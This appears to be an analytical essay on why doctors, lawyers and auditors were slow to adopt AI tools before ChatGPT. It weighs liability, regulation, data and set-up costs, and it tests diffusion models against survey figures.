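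Saenz and colleagues think even the risk in the last row is modest, because people playing jurors in simulated trials often excused the doctor. However, there were few real cases to check the theory against, and one co-author, Michael Abràmoff, founded a company that sells autonomous AI. Richard Anderson, who runs the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, is more worried. In Medical Economics' *'An unstable situation'* (2026), he predicts that whenever a human physician is involved, "that physician will be sued". He points out that electronic health records have led to very few lawsuits against their makers, because patients sue the doctors and hospitals that use them.

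### Two routes to the US market

The FDA requires more of imaging software when no doctor has to check its results. Assistive software, where a doctor still reads every scan and signs the report, only has to pass the usual test of equivalence to an older product. According to Works in Progress, the maker of autonomous software must also show that it will reject scans it can't handle, such as blurry ones or those from an unusual scanner. The FDA asks for this because a hidden fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

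Almost every medical AI product of the period went through FDA review as a tool to assist clinicians. Approval on those terms was easy enough for more than 500 devices to reach the market by 2023, so the approval process doesn't explain why hospitals bought so few of them. The process may help explain why the devices saved so little time, since a radiologist still had to read the whole scan.

### An eye test with a guarantee

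The best test of the liability explanation is IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which the FDA authorised in April 2018 as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. It is one of the products behind the insurance claims for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software immediately determines whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist.

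In a trial with 900 patients, the software caught 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. If a clinic tested 1,000 patients and 100 had more than mild disease, the software would find 87 of them, miss 13, and send 84 of the other patients to a specialist unnecessarily. No doctor would look at the photographs of the 13 it missed, so the clinic needs to know who pays if one of them loses their sight.

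The FDA (2018) set strict limits on the use of IDx-DR. It is for adults with diabetes who have never been diagnosed with retinopathy, and clinics must use one camera, the Topcon NW400. The software needs two photographs of sufficient resolution, and if glare or poor focus spoils them, it must stop and refer the patient.

Clinics that kept to these limits had considerable protection. The maker, Digital Diagnostics, says in its brochure that it assumes liability for its algorithms' performance. Under its contract, it reimburses the clinic for damages caused by the software's mistakes, provided the clinic followed the FDA label exactly. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes this arrangement as "innovative but exceptional". The American Diabetes Association also accepted autonomous AI for this test in its 2020 standards of care, so a doctor who used it was following accepted practice.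 Medicare's standard price for the test was $45.75, according to Manatt.

Clinics rarely used AI to detect diabetic retinopathy. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) reports on the records of about five million patients with diabetes at 62 US healthcare organisations. Between 2021 and 2023, these organisations used the billing code for such AI only 3,440 times, or for fewer than one patient in 1,000, even though the code covers several competing products. The rate barely changed, from 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 to 58.6 in 2023. Over the same period, the use of remote eye imaging interpreted by people rose by 185%, though from a low base, so clinics were increasingly willing to photograph patients' eyes but mostly had people read the images.

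The insurance claims described earlier did show fast growth, reaching 15,097 for the test by June 2023. More than 80% of the AI patients in Hutton's account were in the South, so a few organisations may have driven Hutton's count, and it could have missed growth elsewhere. The two sources agree better on totals than on trends. The claims database covers about 40% of US claims, so 15,097 suggests very roughly 38,000 tests nationwide, or about one for every 1,000 Americans with diabetes.

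*A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless called the device "widely implemented", and the maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it. The device could be in that many clinics and still have done few tests if most clinics use it rarely. If 1,000 clinics had carried out all 38,000 tests, each would have averaged about 16 a year. The real average was probably higher, because fewer clinics would have had the device in those years. Eyes On Eyecare (December 2025) still called uptake minimal, but its evidence is the same count of 3,440 uses, which ends in 2023.

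Poor accuracy is an unlikely reason for the slow adoption. Eyes On Eyecare reports that EyeArt, a rival product, caught 95% of cases across 17 studies. Payment is a more likely reason, because a settled price may still be unprofitable. A clinic that tested 200 patients a year at Medicare's rate would take in $9,150, which would have to cover the camera, the software and staff time. The maker's guarantee was also limited. If staff tested someone whose earlier diagnosis was in another clinic's records, they would be using the product outside its label and might lose the maker's protection.

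*Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* reviewed 18 studies from ten countries. The studies mentioned clinical efficiency more often than any other factor related to the healthcare system, and education more often than any other factor related to staff. Liability might still matter for other autonomous products, whose makers do not promise to accept it. But a forecaster who expected clinics to hand over a diagnosis as soon as someone else accepted liability would have been wrong about the first product whose maker did so.

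### What insurers exclude

Works in Progress argues that malpractice insurers hold back autonomous AI. It quotes contract wording that covers only readings "reviewed and authenticated by a licensed physician", but doesn't name a policy that contains it. It also cites the insurer Berkley's "Absolute AI Exclusion". According to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, Berkley wrote that clause for three other kinds of insurance, which mostly protect company directors, professional firms and people who manage pension plans, so the clause is weak evidence about doctors' malpractice cover.

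Other exclusions are recent. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) reports that an industry body whose standard forms many insurers use introduced an optional generative AI exclusion for general business liability policies in 2026, much too late to explain slow adoption before ChatGPT. Medical Economics (2025) reports that The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, had no AI exclusion in October 2025 and said it would still defend a doctor if AI played a part in a claim. Some other malpractice insurers were adding special terms for practices that rely heavily on AI.

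Covington's *AI Brings New Insurance Concerns for Healthcare Providers* (2023) reports that doctors' top concern in an American Medical Association survey was whether malpractice insurance would cover AI tools. Yet most doctors in the survey were using AI or planning to use it soon.

In its 2026 survey, the American Medical Association asked doctors to rank seven regulatory actions by how much they would increase trust and adoption. A clear liability framework came first, with an average rank of 3.0 and 31% of respondents putting it at the top. Monitoring products after they go on sale came next, at 3.4. The ranking covered only regulatory actions, though. When asked what a tool itself needed, 88% of doctors rated proof of safety and effectiveness as important, and 86% said the same of data privacy.

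Doctors' use of AI had already risen sharply without any such framework. Doctors who use AI also have more reason to want legal protection than those who don't, so the ranking may partly result from adoption. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the association called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when AI products injure patients.

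### What audit regulators ask for

Audit regulators haven't banned AI, but they still hold auditors responsible for work done with it. In July 2024, staff at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates US audit firms, reported that the firms they had spoken to were using generative AI mainly for administrative work and research, and expected the person using it to remain responsible for the result.

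In June 2025 the UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in audits, with an example of how a team might use an AI tool and what the team should document. An accompanying review found that the six largest firms weren't formally measuring how their automated tools affected audit quality. If fear of the regulator had been the main reason these firms were slow to adopt AI, they would probably have measured this early, since they'd need the evidence to defend a disputed audit.

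### Invented citations

Lawyers got a very public warning about AI in June 2023, when the judge in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after the lawyers filed a brief containing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up.

US courts recorded 487 instances of AI errors in court documents in 2025, more than ten times the 2024 total. Licensed attorneys were responsible for 37.8% of these filings, about 184. Most of the rest probably came from people representing themselves, who do not risk losing a licence. The counts come from LawSites' account of a report by the legal software company SurePoint Technologies, which draws on a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin.

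The US has about 1.3 million lawyers, so 184 bad filings are roughly one for every 7,000 lawyers. The true number is higher, because the database only includes errors that someone noticed. The tenfold rise is much faster than the growth in lawyers' use of AI, which roughly doubled in Texas between 2024 and 2026. Some of the difference probably comes from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully.

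The warnings didn't stop lawyers from using AI, even for legal research, the task that caused the trouble. In SurePoint's report, research was the most common use of generative AI, at 40% of users, followed by drafting communications at 25%. Although 81% of leaders at mid-sized firms said their firm had concerns about its reliability and risk, 63% of such firms had formally adopted it. A lawyer can look up a cited case in a minute or two, so the sensible response to the risk is to check the citation, and AI can still save time on the rest of the work.

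### Drafts and final decisions

A narrower version of the liability argument fits better. In this version, liability discourages professionals from handing final decisions to AI, but hardly discourages them from using it for drafts and summaries they check themselves.

There is strong evidence that liability does little to slow the adoption of AI for drafting. Lawyers and doctors adopted LLMs in large numbers while remaining fully responsible for the results. So liability can't explain most of the slow adoption before 2022 either, because the early tools also mostly left the decision to a person. Radiologists still read the scans that a bleed detector flagged, and auditors still investigated the unusual ledger entries that software flagged.

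Technology-assisted review was different because lawyers used the software's ranking to decide which documents nobody would read. They had to answer for that choice, which may help explain why even specialists were slow to make the tool their normal method. But lawyers accepted keyword searches, which also leave documents unread.

The part about final decisions is harder to test, because professionals have had few chances to hand them over to AI. Doctors do use AI much less for diagnosis than for summarising research, as we would expect if they feared liability. But LLMs are also better suited to summarising, and as of 2025 the FDA had not authorised any device that used one. The eye test shows that clinics can be slow to hand over a decision even when the test's maker accepts liability.

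AI agents that act more independently may provide better evidence of whether liability slows adoption. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, told a Newsweek event that hospitals and the leading AI companies were in a "standoff" over who would be responsible for agents and control them. In Utah, a company called Doctronic is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals and has bought malpractice insurance. If clinics quickly adopt insured agents like this one but avoid similar uninsured ones, that would be good evidence that liability had been holding them back.

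## Did scarce data and costly set-up slow adoption?

Even a hospital with no worries about payment or lawsuits had to get a single-task tool working. Developers usually needed thousands of expert-labelled examples, and software that did well on one hospital's scans sometimes did worse on another's. The buyer then had to connect the tool to its systems and train its staff. Someone trying a chatbot can skip nearly all of this, so scarce data and costly set-up could explain both the slow uptake before ChatGPT and the jump after it.

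### What labels cost

*CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) gives an unusually clear account of the labelling done to train software to find 41 types of clause in contracts, such as those that stop a company from passing a contract to someone else. After 70 to 100 hours of training each, law students followed more than 100 pages of rules to label 13,101 clauses in 510 contracts. Three more people checked every label.

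Hendrycks and colleagues put the value of this work at over $2 million. They assumed that at least four people read each of the 9,283 pages, at five to ten minutes a page and $500 an hour, which comes to $1.5 million to $3.1 million. But $500 an hour is what a large law firm charges for a lawyer, and students did most of the reading. At $50 an hour, the work would cost roughly $150,000 to $310,000, which a software company could afford if it sold the result to many firms.

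The labels made a large difference. Training one model on about 400 labelled contracts instead of about 40 raised its score from 27.6% to 42.6%, on a measure that combines precision and recall. Adding a huge collection of unlabelled contracts raised the score by less than three points. Even the best model, when set to find 80% of the important clauses, had a precision of 44%, so a lawyer would have had to read more than one irrelevant passage for every useful one.

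A contract tool can reuse its labels for the next client, but technology-assisted review needs new ones for every lawsuit. A lawyer's decisions about which documents are relevant to a patent dispute don't help find emails about an unfair dismissal. *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows* (2021) points out that the cost also depends on who labels the documents. Suppose a senior lawyer who charges $400 an hour labels 1,500 documents at a rate of 50 an hour, for a total of $12,000. Contract lawyers then read a fifth of the documents at $1 each.

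| | 5,000 documents | 200,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Contract lawyers read everything | $5,000 | $200,000 |
| Senior lawyer trains the software, contract lawyers read a fifth | $13,000 | $52,000 |

The software loses money on the small case and saves $148,000 on the large one. This fits Remus and Levy's point that it wasn't worth training for a few thousand documents. But continuous active learning has no separate training stage, and lawyers could use it years before ChatGPT. Labelling costs therefore explain little of why specialists were slow to adopt technology-assisted review.

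Labels matter even less in accounting, where the ledger detectors don't need any.

### Limits on pooling data

Developers could have shared the cost of data by pooling it, but the law and professional rules made this hard. US lawyers generally can't reveal information about a client's case without the client's consent, and accountants have a similar duty. US hospitals can share records without each patient's consent once they remove names, dates and other identifying details. Removing these details is manageable for a scan but difficult for a doctor's typed notes, where they can appear anywhere.

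In the survey reported by the Law Gazette, researchers at Oxford and the Law Society suggested that a lack of training data might be holding back AI in English law firms. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided the problem by using public contracts that companies had filed with the SEC. Those contracts are more complicated and more heavily negotiated than most, so a model trained on them may be a poor fit for a small firm's work.

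Limits on data raised the cost of developing AI but did not prevent it. Aidoc trained its bleed detector on scans from nine sites, and IBM bought the health data company Truven in 2016 for $2.6 billion, partly to get access to 100 million patient records. This favoured a few large suppliers that could pay for data.

### Accuracy at other hospitals

Buyers also had reason to doubt that a tool would work as well for them as it had in tests. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained and tested pneumonia-detection software on 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. In three of five comparisons, the software did worse on X-rays from a hospital that had not supplied the training data.

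Part of the reason was that the software could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, a task similar software did correctly more than 99.9% of the time. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health, so a model trained on both could score well by identifying the hospital. On new images from these two hospitals, the model ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without 93% of the time. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have scored 86%.

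At Indiana University, where this trick was useless, the model scored 82%. That figure is uncertain because the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia. But when Zech and colleagues equalized the share of pneumonia cases in the training data from the two hospitals, the model did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals whose data it was trained on. More data from more hospitals is therefore not enough if the hospitals differ in ways that the software can exploit.

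Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, compared AI models' results on scans from their original hospitals and from elsewhere in 77 studies, and found an average loss of 6% elsewhere. The results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss, and 78% of the studies reported a loss of 10% or less. Works in Progress reports that accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on other hospitals' scans, but a fall that large is unusual. Kelly and colleagues suspect that researchers tend not to publish bad results, so the true average may be worse.

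A hospital couldn't easily tell whether it was buying a typical tool or a bad one. According to Works in Progress, 38% of the 2024 models that reported their number of test sites had been tested at only one hospital. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public records of 903 AI devices. According to those records, 24% of the devices had no clinical study. The records for another 20% didn't mention whether one had been done. Earlier buyers had even less information. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, found that the share of device summaries mentioning tests at several sites rose from about 20% to over 50% as the FDA's list grew.

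The safe course was to test the tool locally, which takes work. To check that a detector catches 90% of a hospital's bleeds, give or take five percentage points, the hospital needs about 140 scans that show a bleed. If one scan in ten shows a bleed, someone has to run about 1,400 old scans through the software and compare its answers with the radiologists' reports. A tool that looks for a different problem needs a similar test.

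Uneven accuracy probably limited how much radiologists relied on AI tools, since 94% of users in the 2020 American survey said performance was inconsistent. Uneven accuracy explains less well why other radiologists didn't buy the tools. Most non-users in the survey saw no benefit in AI, which suggests that better accuracy alone wouldn't have persuaded them.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology shows what could go wrong when a supplier had too little data. For each cancer patient, it listed a preferred treatment, alternatives and treatments to avoid. IBM began developing it in 2012 with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, and was selling it to other hospitals within a few years.

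STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reported that most of the cases used to train Watson were invented, although IBM executives had said it drew on data from real patients. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering supplied the recommended treatments. By July 2017 there were 635 training cases for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer. The software learned these doctors' preferences and had no training data on patient survival.

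Memorial Sloan Kettering started with real cases but switched to invented ones because standards of care were changing too fast for old records to reflect current treatments. The hospital's lead trainer said that guidelines for advanced lung cancer had once changed worldwide within a week. Medical labels can go out of date, so a supplier has to keep paying for new ones.

The documents described several unsafe recommendations, including one to give a man who was already bleeding a drug that can cause severe bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering believed this was a system test, not advice about a real patient, and the documents contained no mention of harm to patients.

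Doctors elsewhere often disagreed with Watson. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a September 2017 STAT investigation that appears in Scientific American, reported that a Copenhagen hospital dropped the project after its doctors agreed with only about 33% of the recommendations. They thought Watson relied too heavily on American studies. In South Korea, the national insurance system didn't cover the treatment that Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. By 2018, according to the trade magazine MM+M, more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back their cancer projects with Watson.

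Better data would have solved only part of the problem. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, Watson recommended a chemotherapy the doctors had already chosen for a lung cancer patient, so a correct answer gave them little except reassurance. Hospitals also paid $200 to $1,000 per patient. Watson seems to have been most useful at a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists, where doctors followed nearly all of its advice. That account comes from a manager whose company owned most of the hospital.

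IBM told STAT in 2018 that 230 hospitals were using Watson for Oncology, up from just over 50 a year earlier. But according to IBM's fuller statement in Fortune (2018), the 230 also included users of its genomics products, so it is unclear how much the use of Watson for Oncology grew.

### Committees, record systems and training

Watson was also expensive to link to patients' records. Jupiter had a nurse type in the details instead, which took about 90 minutes a week. The leader of a separate Watson project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas told STAT that her team spent countless hours trying to get the software to cope with the abbreviations and errors in medical notes. The hospital then changed its record system, and nobody updated the Watson software to work with the new one. MD Anderson spent $62 million over more than four years without using the software to treat patients.

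Organisations usually guard against such mistakes by having several departments approve a purchase. In a hospital these might include radiology, security, legal and finance, and any of them can delay it. The delay can be worthwhile, as MD Anderson's case shows. According to CIO, a technology magazine, MD Anderson paid almost all the money to IBM and the consultancy PwC without its board's approval.

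Law firms faced a confusing market. ILTA's 2020 survey, *Legal AI Tools*, asked members about 99 products. Its introduction quotes a company lawyer who said everyone wanted AI but "no one knows what it can do". Few lawyers had the training to find out. In the Oxford and Law Society survey, only half the solicitors had received any training in legal technology in the previous three years. 3% had training in data analytics, although 71% expected to need it. Audit partners also named a shortage of trained people as their main barrier.

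Much of this cost is the same however many people use the tool. If choosing, checking and connecting a product costs $50,000, that is $50 per lawyer at a firm of 1,000 and $5,000 per lawyer at a firm of ten. This helps explain why large organisations were ahead in adopting AI in all three professions before 2022.

### What the chatbot changed

A lawyer could try ChatGPT in a few minutes by opening a web page and pasting in a paragraph. The basic version was free, and the paid version, released in early 2023, cost $20 a month. A year's subscription cost less than one hour of a lawyer's time at Marsh & Cole's $300 rate.

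With LLMs, users no longer needed a model trained on labelled examples of their task. Developers still pay experts to write and grade answers, but one model then serves every profession. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) reports that the best LLMs scored higher on three legal tests than older models that researchers had trained specially for those tests. The paper calls this comparison informal, because the LLMs answered only 30 questions per test, some of which were simplified.

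The decision to adopt also moved from organisations to individuals, so an associate could use a chatbot before the firm's committee had considered it.

Solo lawyers had always decided for themselves whether to use AI, so a change in who decides can't explain why their use rose by 18 points between the ABA's 2022 and 2024 surveys. At firms of 100 or more lawyers, use rose only slightly more, by 23 points. This suggests that what the tool could do, and how little it cost to try, mattered more than who made the decision. The comparison is crude, since the groups were small and the early tools had suited solo lawyers badly.

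People's freedom to decide for themselves still mattered. At least 17% of Thomson Reuters' respondents used public AI tools before their employers did, and they would have gone without AI if only organisations could have adopted it.

Firms that blocked public chatbots but bought an LLM product for their staff could provide better evidence. If their lawyers took up AI as quickly as lawyers who were free to sign up on their own, it hardly mattered whether the firm or the individual made the decision. A large firm could also give out licences in a random order and record who was already using a chatbot privately. It would help to know how many professionals used free single-task tools, such as translation websites, before 2022. Individuals could adopt those without labelling data or getting a committee's approval, so wide use would suggest that the need for an organisation to buy the other tools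 had been a serious obstacle.

### Data problems in 2026

Developers need fewer labels to build a tool with LLMs, but they still need labels to check it. *ContractEval* (2025) tests how well LLMs review contracts, using clauses that students labelled for Hendrycks and colleagues. Confidentiality makes such tests hard to repeat on real cases. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) was possible because the law firm Redgrave released data from a case study to independent researchers.

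Using client files also brings back some of the old set-up work. A chatbot can draft a general letter with no preparation, but it needs a client's documents to answer questions about that client's affairs. The firm has to decide who may upload them, check what the supplier does with them, and perhaps connect the software to its own document system. Individuals can't easily do this alone, so uses of AI that rely on client files may spread only as fast as firms set them up.

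AI medical devices still have the problems that Zech and colleagues described. Only 3 of 1,357 cleared devices had been tested on patient outcomes, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). Cajas Ordóñez advises buyers to ask whether the patients in a device's tests resemble their own, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

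If a model works poorly on local scans, retraining it on them may not be a quick fix, because the maker generally needs new FDA approval for the changed version. The FDA now lets makers agree a plan for certain updates in advance, but Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found such plans for only 28 of the 168 devices the agency authorised in 2024.

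## Could a standard diffusion model have predicted the slow start and the jump?

Task coverage, payment, liability and set-up costs might explain why a professional adopts or ignores a tool, but they don't give an adoption figure for a particular year. Diffusion models do, and researchers had been using them for more than half a century by 2015, so a forecaster could have applied one to lawyers.

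Diffusion models fall into three main families. In contagion models, people take up a technology because others have. In threshold models, each person takes it up once the benefit to them exceeds the cost. Staged models add up the years a technology spends in each stage between working in principle and being in general use.

### Copying other users

The simplest contagion model is the logistic curve, the standard formula for an S-curve:

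share using the technology = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, t₀ is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling, and k sets how steep the curve is. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/k years, so a k of 0.5 means roughly nine years. In this model, adoption spreads like an infection, so growth is slow at first because few users exist to copy, and slow at the end because few non-users are left.

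An infection needs someone to start it, and a curve based purely on copying doesn't explain where the first users come from. Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, solved this in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) by giving people two reasons to adopt:

chance that a non-user adopts this year = p + q × (users so far / ceiling)

*Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* describes p as the chance of adopting independently and q as the strength of imitation. Suppose p is 0.03, q is 0.38 and all lawyers are possible users. When nobody has the tool, lawyers adopt it at a rate of about 3 in 100 a year. Once 20 in 100 have it, the chance for each of the others is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.20, or about 11%, so eight or nine of the remaining 80 adopt it over the next year.

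Bass tested the formula on eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted well when sales would peak. *Diffusion of New Products* describes the pattern as recurring across many products and countries. But that record is biased toward successes, because researchers mostly fit these curves to products that sold well enough to produce one. A forecaster in 2015 didn't know whether AI for lawyers would be one of those products.

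### The Bass model and the lawyers

To get the share of users in any year, we can solve Bass's equation for the time t since launch:

share = ceiling × (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

With 2015 as the launch year, p = 0.03, q = 0.38 and a ceiling of 100%, the predicted share for 2020 is 33%. At t = 5, e^(−0.41 × 5) is 0.129, and 0.871 / (1 + 12.67 × 0.129) is 0.33. The share in the ABA's survey for that year was 7%.

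The obvious fix is to lower the ceiling on adoption, since the early tools suited only some lawyers. A ceiling of 20% gives about 7% in 2020, but 20% was chosen to produce that result.

Another fix is to change p and q. *Product Adoption and Diffusion* gives published averages from 0.0007 to 0.03 for p and from 0.38 to 0.53 for q, so the values above are the highest p and the lowest q in those ranges. It also gives averages for developed countries of 0.001 for p and 0.51 for q. The table compares all three versions with the surveys.

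| Year | Ceiling 100%, p = 0.03, q = 0.38 | Ceiling 20%, p = 0.03, q = 0.38 | Ceiling 100%, p = 0.001, q = 0.51 | Lawyers who reported using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 15% | 3% | 1% | 10% |
| 2020 | 33% | 7% | 2% | 7% |
| 2022 | 55% | 11% | 6% | 10% to 15% |
| 2023 | 65% | 13% | 10% | 11% |
| 2024 | 74% | 15% | 16% | 30% |
| 2026 | 87% | 17% | 35% | 62% |

The last column uses the ABA's figures up to 2024, with the estimate for 2022, and the Texas bar's figure for 2026.

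The first and third versions use reasonable averages and the same ceiling, but their results for 2020 differ by a factor of about 15. Almost all of that difference comes from p. With a p of 0.001, only one lawyer in a thousand adopts independently each year, so for a long time there are few adopters to copy.

The second and third versions give 13% and 10% for 2023, both close to the 11% the ABA found. One of them has a ceiling of 20% and is nearly finished, while the other has a ceiling of 100% and has barely begun. Eight years of data would not have shown which was right. *The Bass Model* defines the ceiling as the number of customers in the target group, "all of whom will eventually adopt the product". The forecaster has to supply that number, and a long-range forecast depends on it more than on any other.

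Neither version predicts the jump. Both give about half of the 30% that the ABA found in 2024, and the version with the low ceiling can never pass 20%.

All three also get the early years wrong, because an S-curve can't fall and the share of lawyers using AI went from 10% to 8% to 7% between 2018 and 2020. Bass's curve can't fall because it counts first purchases, which nobody can undo. The ABA counted lawyers who currently had AI tools, and some of them may have later stopped. The samples were small enough that the true share may have been flat, but a flat series would be almost as hard to fit. A forecaster needs the number of new adopters each year to estimate p and q, and here it would have been minus two points and then minus one.

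The 2015 start date is also a guess. Starting the model in 2017 cuts the first version's prediction for 2020 from 33% to 15%, still twice what the survey found. Starting it in 2012, when a US court first approved predictive coding, raises the prediction to 65%.

Contagion models do better where the product stays much the same. Among European radiologists, 20% used AI in 2018 and 48% in 2024. A logistic curve through those two points, with a ceiling of 100%, has a growth rate (k) of about 0.22 a year and passes through 37% in 2022. The survey published that year found that 40% had practical experience with an AI tool, which is close, although the question was a little different each time. Radiologists in 2024 were still mostly buying detectors of the kind they could buy in 2018, while lawyers had moved to a different kind of product.

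### Adopting when it pays

Economists have long been unhappy with the idea that technology spreads like a contagious disease. In a 1957 study of hybrid corn in the United States, Zvi Griliches fitted a logistic curve to each region and asked why the curves differed. He found that farmers switched faster, and more of them eventually switched, where the new seed was more profitable. Profit explained the steepness and ceiling of the curves, which the contagion model takes as given.

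Paul David went further in the 1960s with his work on the mechanical reaper. A reaper cost about the same whether a farm was large or small, so it paid only on farms that harvested more than a certain acreage. As reapers became cheaper relative to wages, that acreage fell, and reapers could spread to more farms without farmers copying one another. In a 2000 survey of diffusion models, the economist Paul Geroski treated this kind of explanation, in which differences among users alone can produce an S-curve, as the main rival to the contagion view.

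The reaper is quite like a contract analysis tool, whose set-up costs were also largely fixed. Big law firms were the big farms.

In a threshold model, user i adopts when

benefit to user i > cost to user i

and the share of adopters is the share of people for whom this is true. If benefits follow a bell curve, that share is 1 − Φ((cost − average benefit) / spread), where Φ is the normal distribution's running total and the spread is its standard deviation.

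Suppose an AI tool is worth $4,000 a year to the average lawyer, with a spread of $1,500, and costs each lawyer $6,000 in fees, set-up and time spent learning it. Then a better tool arrives that is worth $1,000 more to every lawyer and costs a quarter less.

| | Average benefit | Cost | Share of lawyers who gain by adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool | $4,000 | $6,000 | 9% |
| Better tool, same cost | $5,000 | $6,000 | 25% |
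| Old tool, lower cost | $4,000 | $4,500 | 37% |
| Better tool, lower cost | $5,000 | $4,500 | 63% |

Both changes are modest, yet adoption rises from 9% to 63%. Most lawyers sit near the middle of the bell curve, so when the line moves through the middle, many of them cross it at once. While the line is still in the tail, the same improvements add very few users. A tool could therefore have become steadily better and cheaper for years while surveys showed almost no increase in use.

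Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, apply the same logic to single tasks. They write the net benefit of using AI for a task as

R × v − (1 − R) × C − time − friction

where R is the chance that the AI gets it right, v is the value of a right answer, C is the cost of a wrong one, and friction is the bother of switching between programs. Say a good draft letter is worth $50, a bad one costs $200 to put right, checking takes $15 of a lawyer's time and switching costs $5. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the lawyer loses $7.50 per letter. At 90%, the lawyer gains $5. Alpay and Alpay then define the ceiling as the share of tasks with a positive result, which gives a forecaster something to calculate instead of a number to guess.

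A threshold model explains the lawyers' record much better than a model in which firms copy one another. Before 2022, the threshold was so high that only firms with huge numbers of documents gained from adopting AI. ChatGPT lowered it by doing more tasks for a fraction of the set-up cost.

One fault of the threshold model is that it predicts everyone who gains from a tool will adopt it immediately. ChatGPT was free from November 2022, but in the ABA's 2023 survey only 11% of lawyers reported using AI. People need time to hear about a tool, try it and learn what it is good for, and contagion models describe this process. It therefore makes sense to combine the two models, using the threshold to estimate how many people eventually adopt and contagion to estimate how quickly they do.

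For lawyers, starting from 11% in 2023, raising the ceiling to 85% and leaving p and q at 0.03 and 0.38 gives 18% in 2024 and 35% in 2026. The surveys found 30% and 62%. Even someone who had known in advance about ChatGPT, and how many lawyers could use it, would therefore have forecast far too little adoption with ordinary values of p and q. Doubling p and q gives 26% and 61%, which is close, but we chose both the doubling and the 85% ceiling knowing the survey results.

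One reason to expect a higher speed is that lawyers already had computers and an internet connection. Alpay and Alpay also report an experiment that randomly assigned 850 users to one of three levels of integration between AI features and their existing software. Useful adoption grew at a rate of 0.24 a week in the most integrated group and 0.12 in the least. This matches the reason law firms most often gave for adopting legal AI, that it had appeared in software they already trusted. The experiment is only suggestive, because the paper's main test data are synthetic and the paper gives little detail about the tool.

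The more serious fault is that a threshold model needs the benefit and the cost as inputs, and in 2021 the product they would apply to didn't exist. Errors in these inputs change the forecast most around the jump. In the last row of the table, a cost of $5,500 instead of $4,500 would have lowered predicted adoption from 63% to 37%. Nobody could have forecast the cost of a future chatbot, including the time spent checking its work, to within $1,000 a year per lawyer.

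### McKinsey's stages

The best-known staged model of the period came from the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, which published its automation scenarios in 2017. For each kind of work activity, the model adds up the time it takes for the technology to become able to do the activity, for someone to build a product, for the product to cost no more than the workers who do the activity now, and for employers to adopt it along an S-curve.

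If software could in principle review leases from 2020, and a product took two years to build and another two to match the cost of a junior lawyer, adoption would start in 2024. McKinsey estimated that technologies of the past half-century took about eight to 28 years from commercial release to reach 90% adoption, the Wall Street Journal (2018) reported. At that pace, the lease tool would reach 90% adoption between about 2032 and 2052.

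The uncertainty in each stage adds up. The McKinsey Global Institute concluded that half of today's work activities could be automated by 2055, give or take 20 years. It said the pace would depend on factors including the cost of the technology, the supply of workers and whether regulators and the public accepted it, a more complete list than any of the decade's other famous forecasts used.

But the forecast's range is so wide that the record can hardly contradict it. Counting from 2015, eight to 28 years puts 90% adoption among lawyers between 2023 and 2043. Lawyers didn't reach 90% by 2023, but they still could by 2043. The forecast would have been just as hard to contradict if ChatGPT had never appeared. It also concerned how much work machines would do, which is closer to depth of use than to adoption, so the sudden rise in the number of lawyers with a chatbot doesn't test it directly.

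In 2023, McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* moved the model's range to between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045, about a decade earlier than before. The change came from new inputs reflecting generative AI's ability to understand ordinary language, which is needed for activities that take up 25% of all working time.

McKinsey published some of the revised inputs in *Automatic for the people*, which shows the share of each kind of work that technology could automate.

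| Kind of work | Without generative AI | With generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dealing with stakeholders | 24% | 45% |
| Processing data | 73% | 90.5% |
| Collecting data | 68% | 79% |
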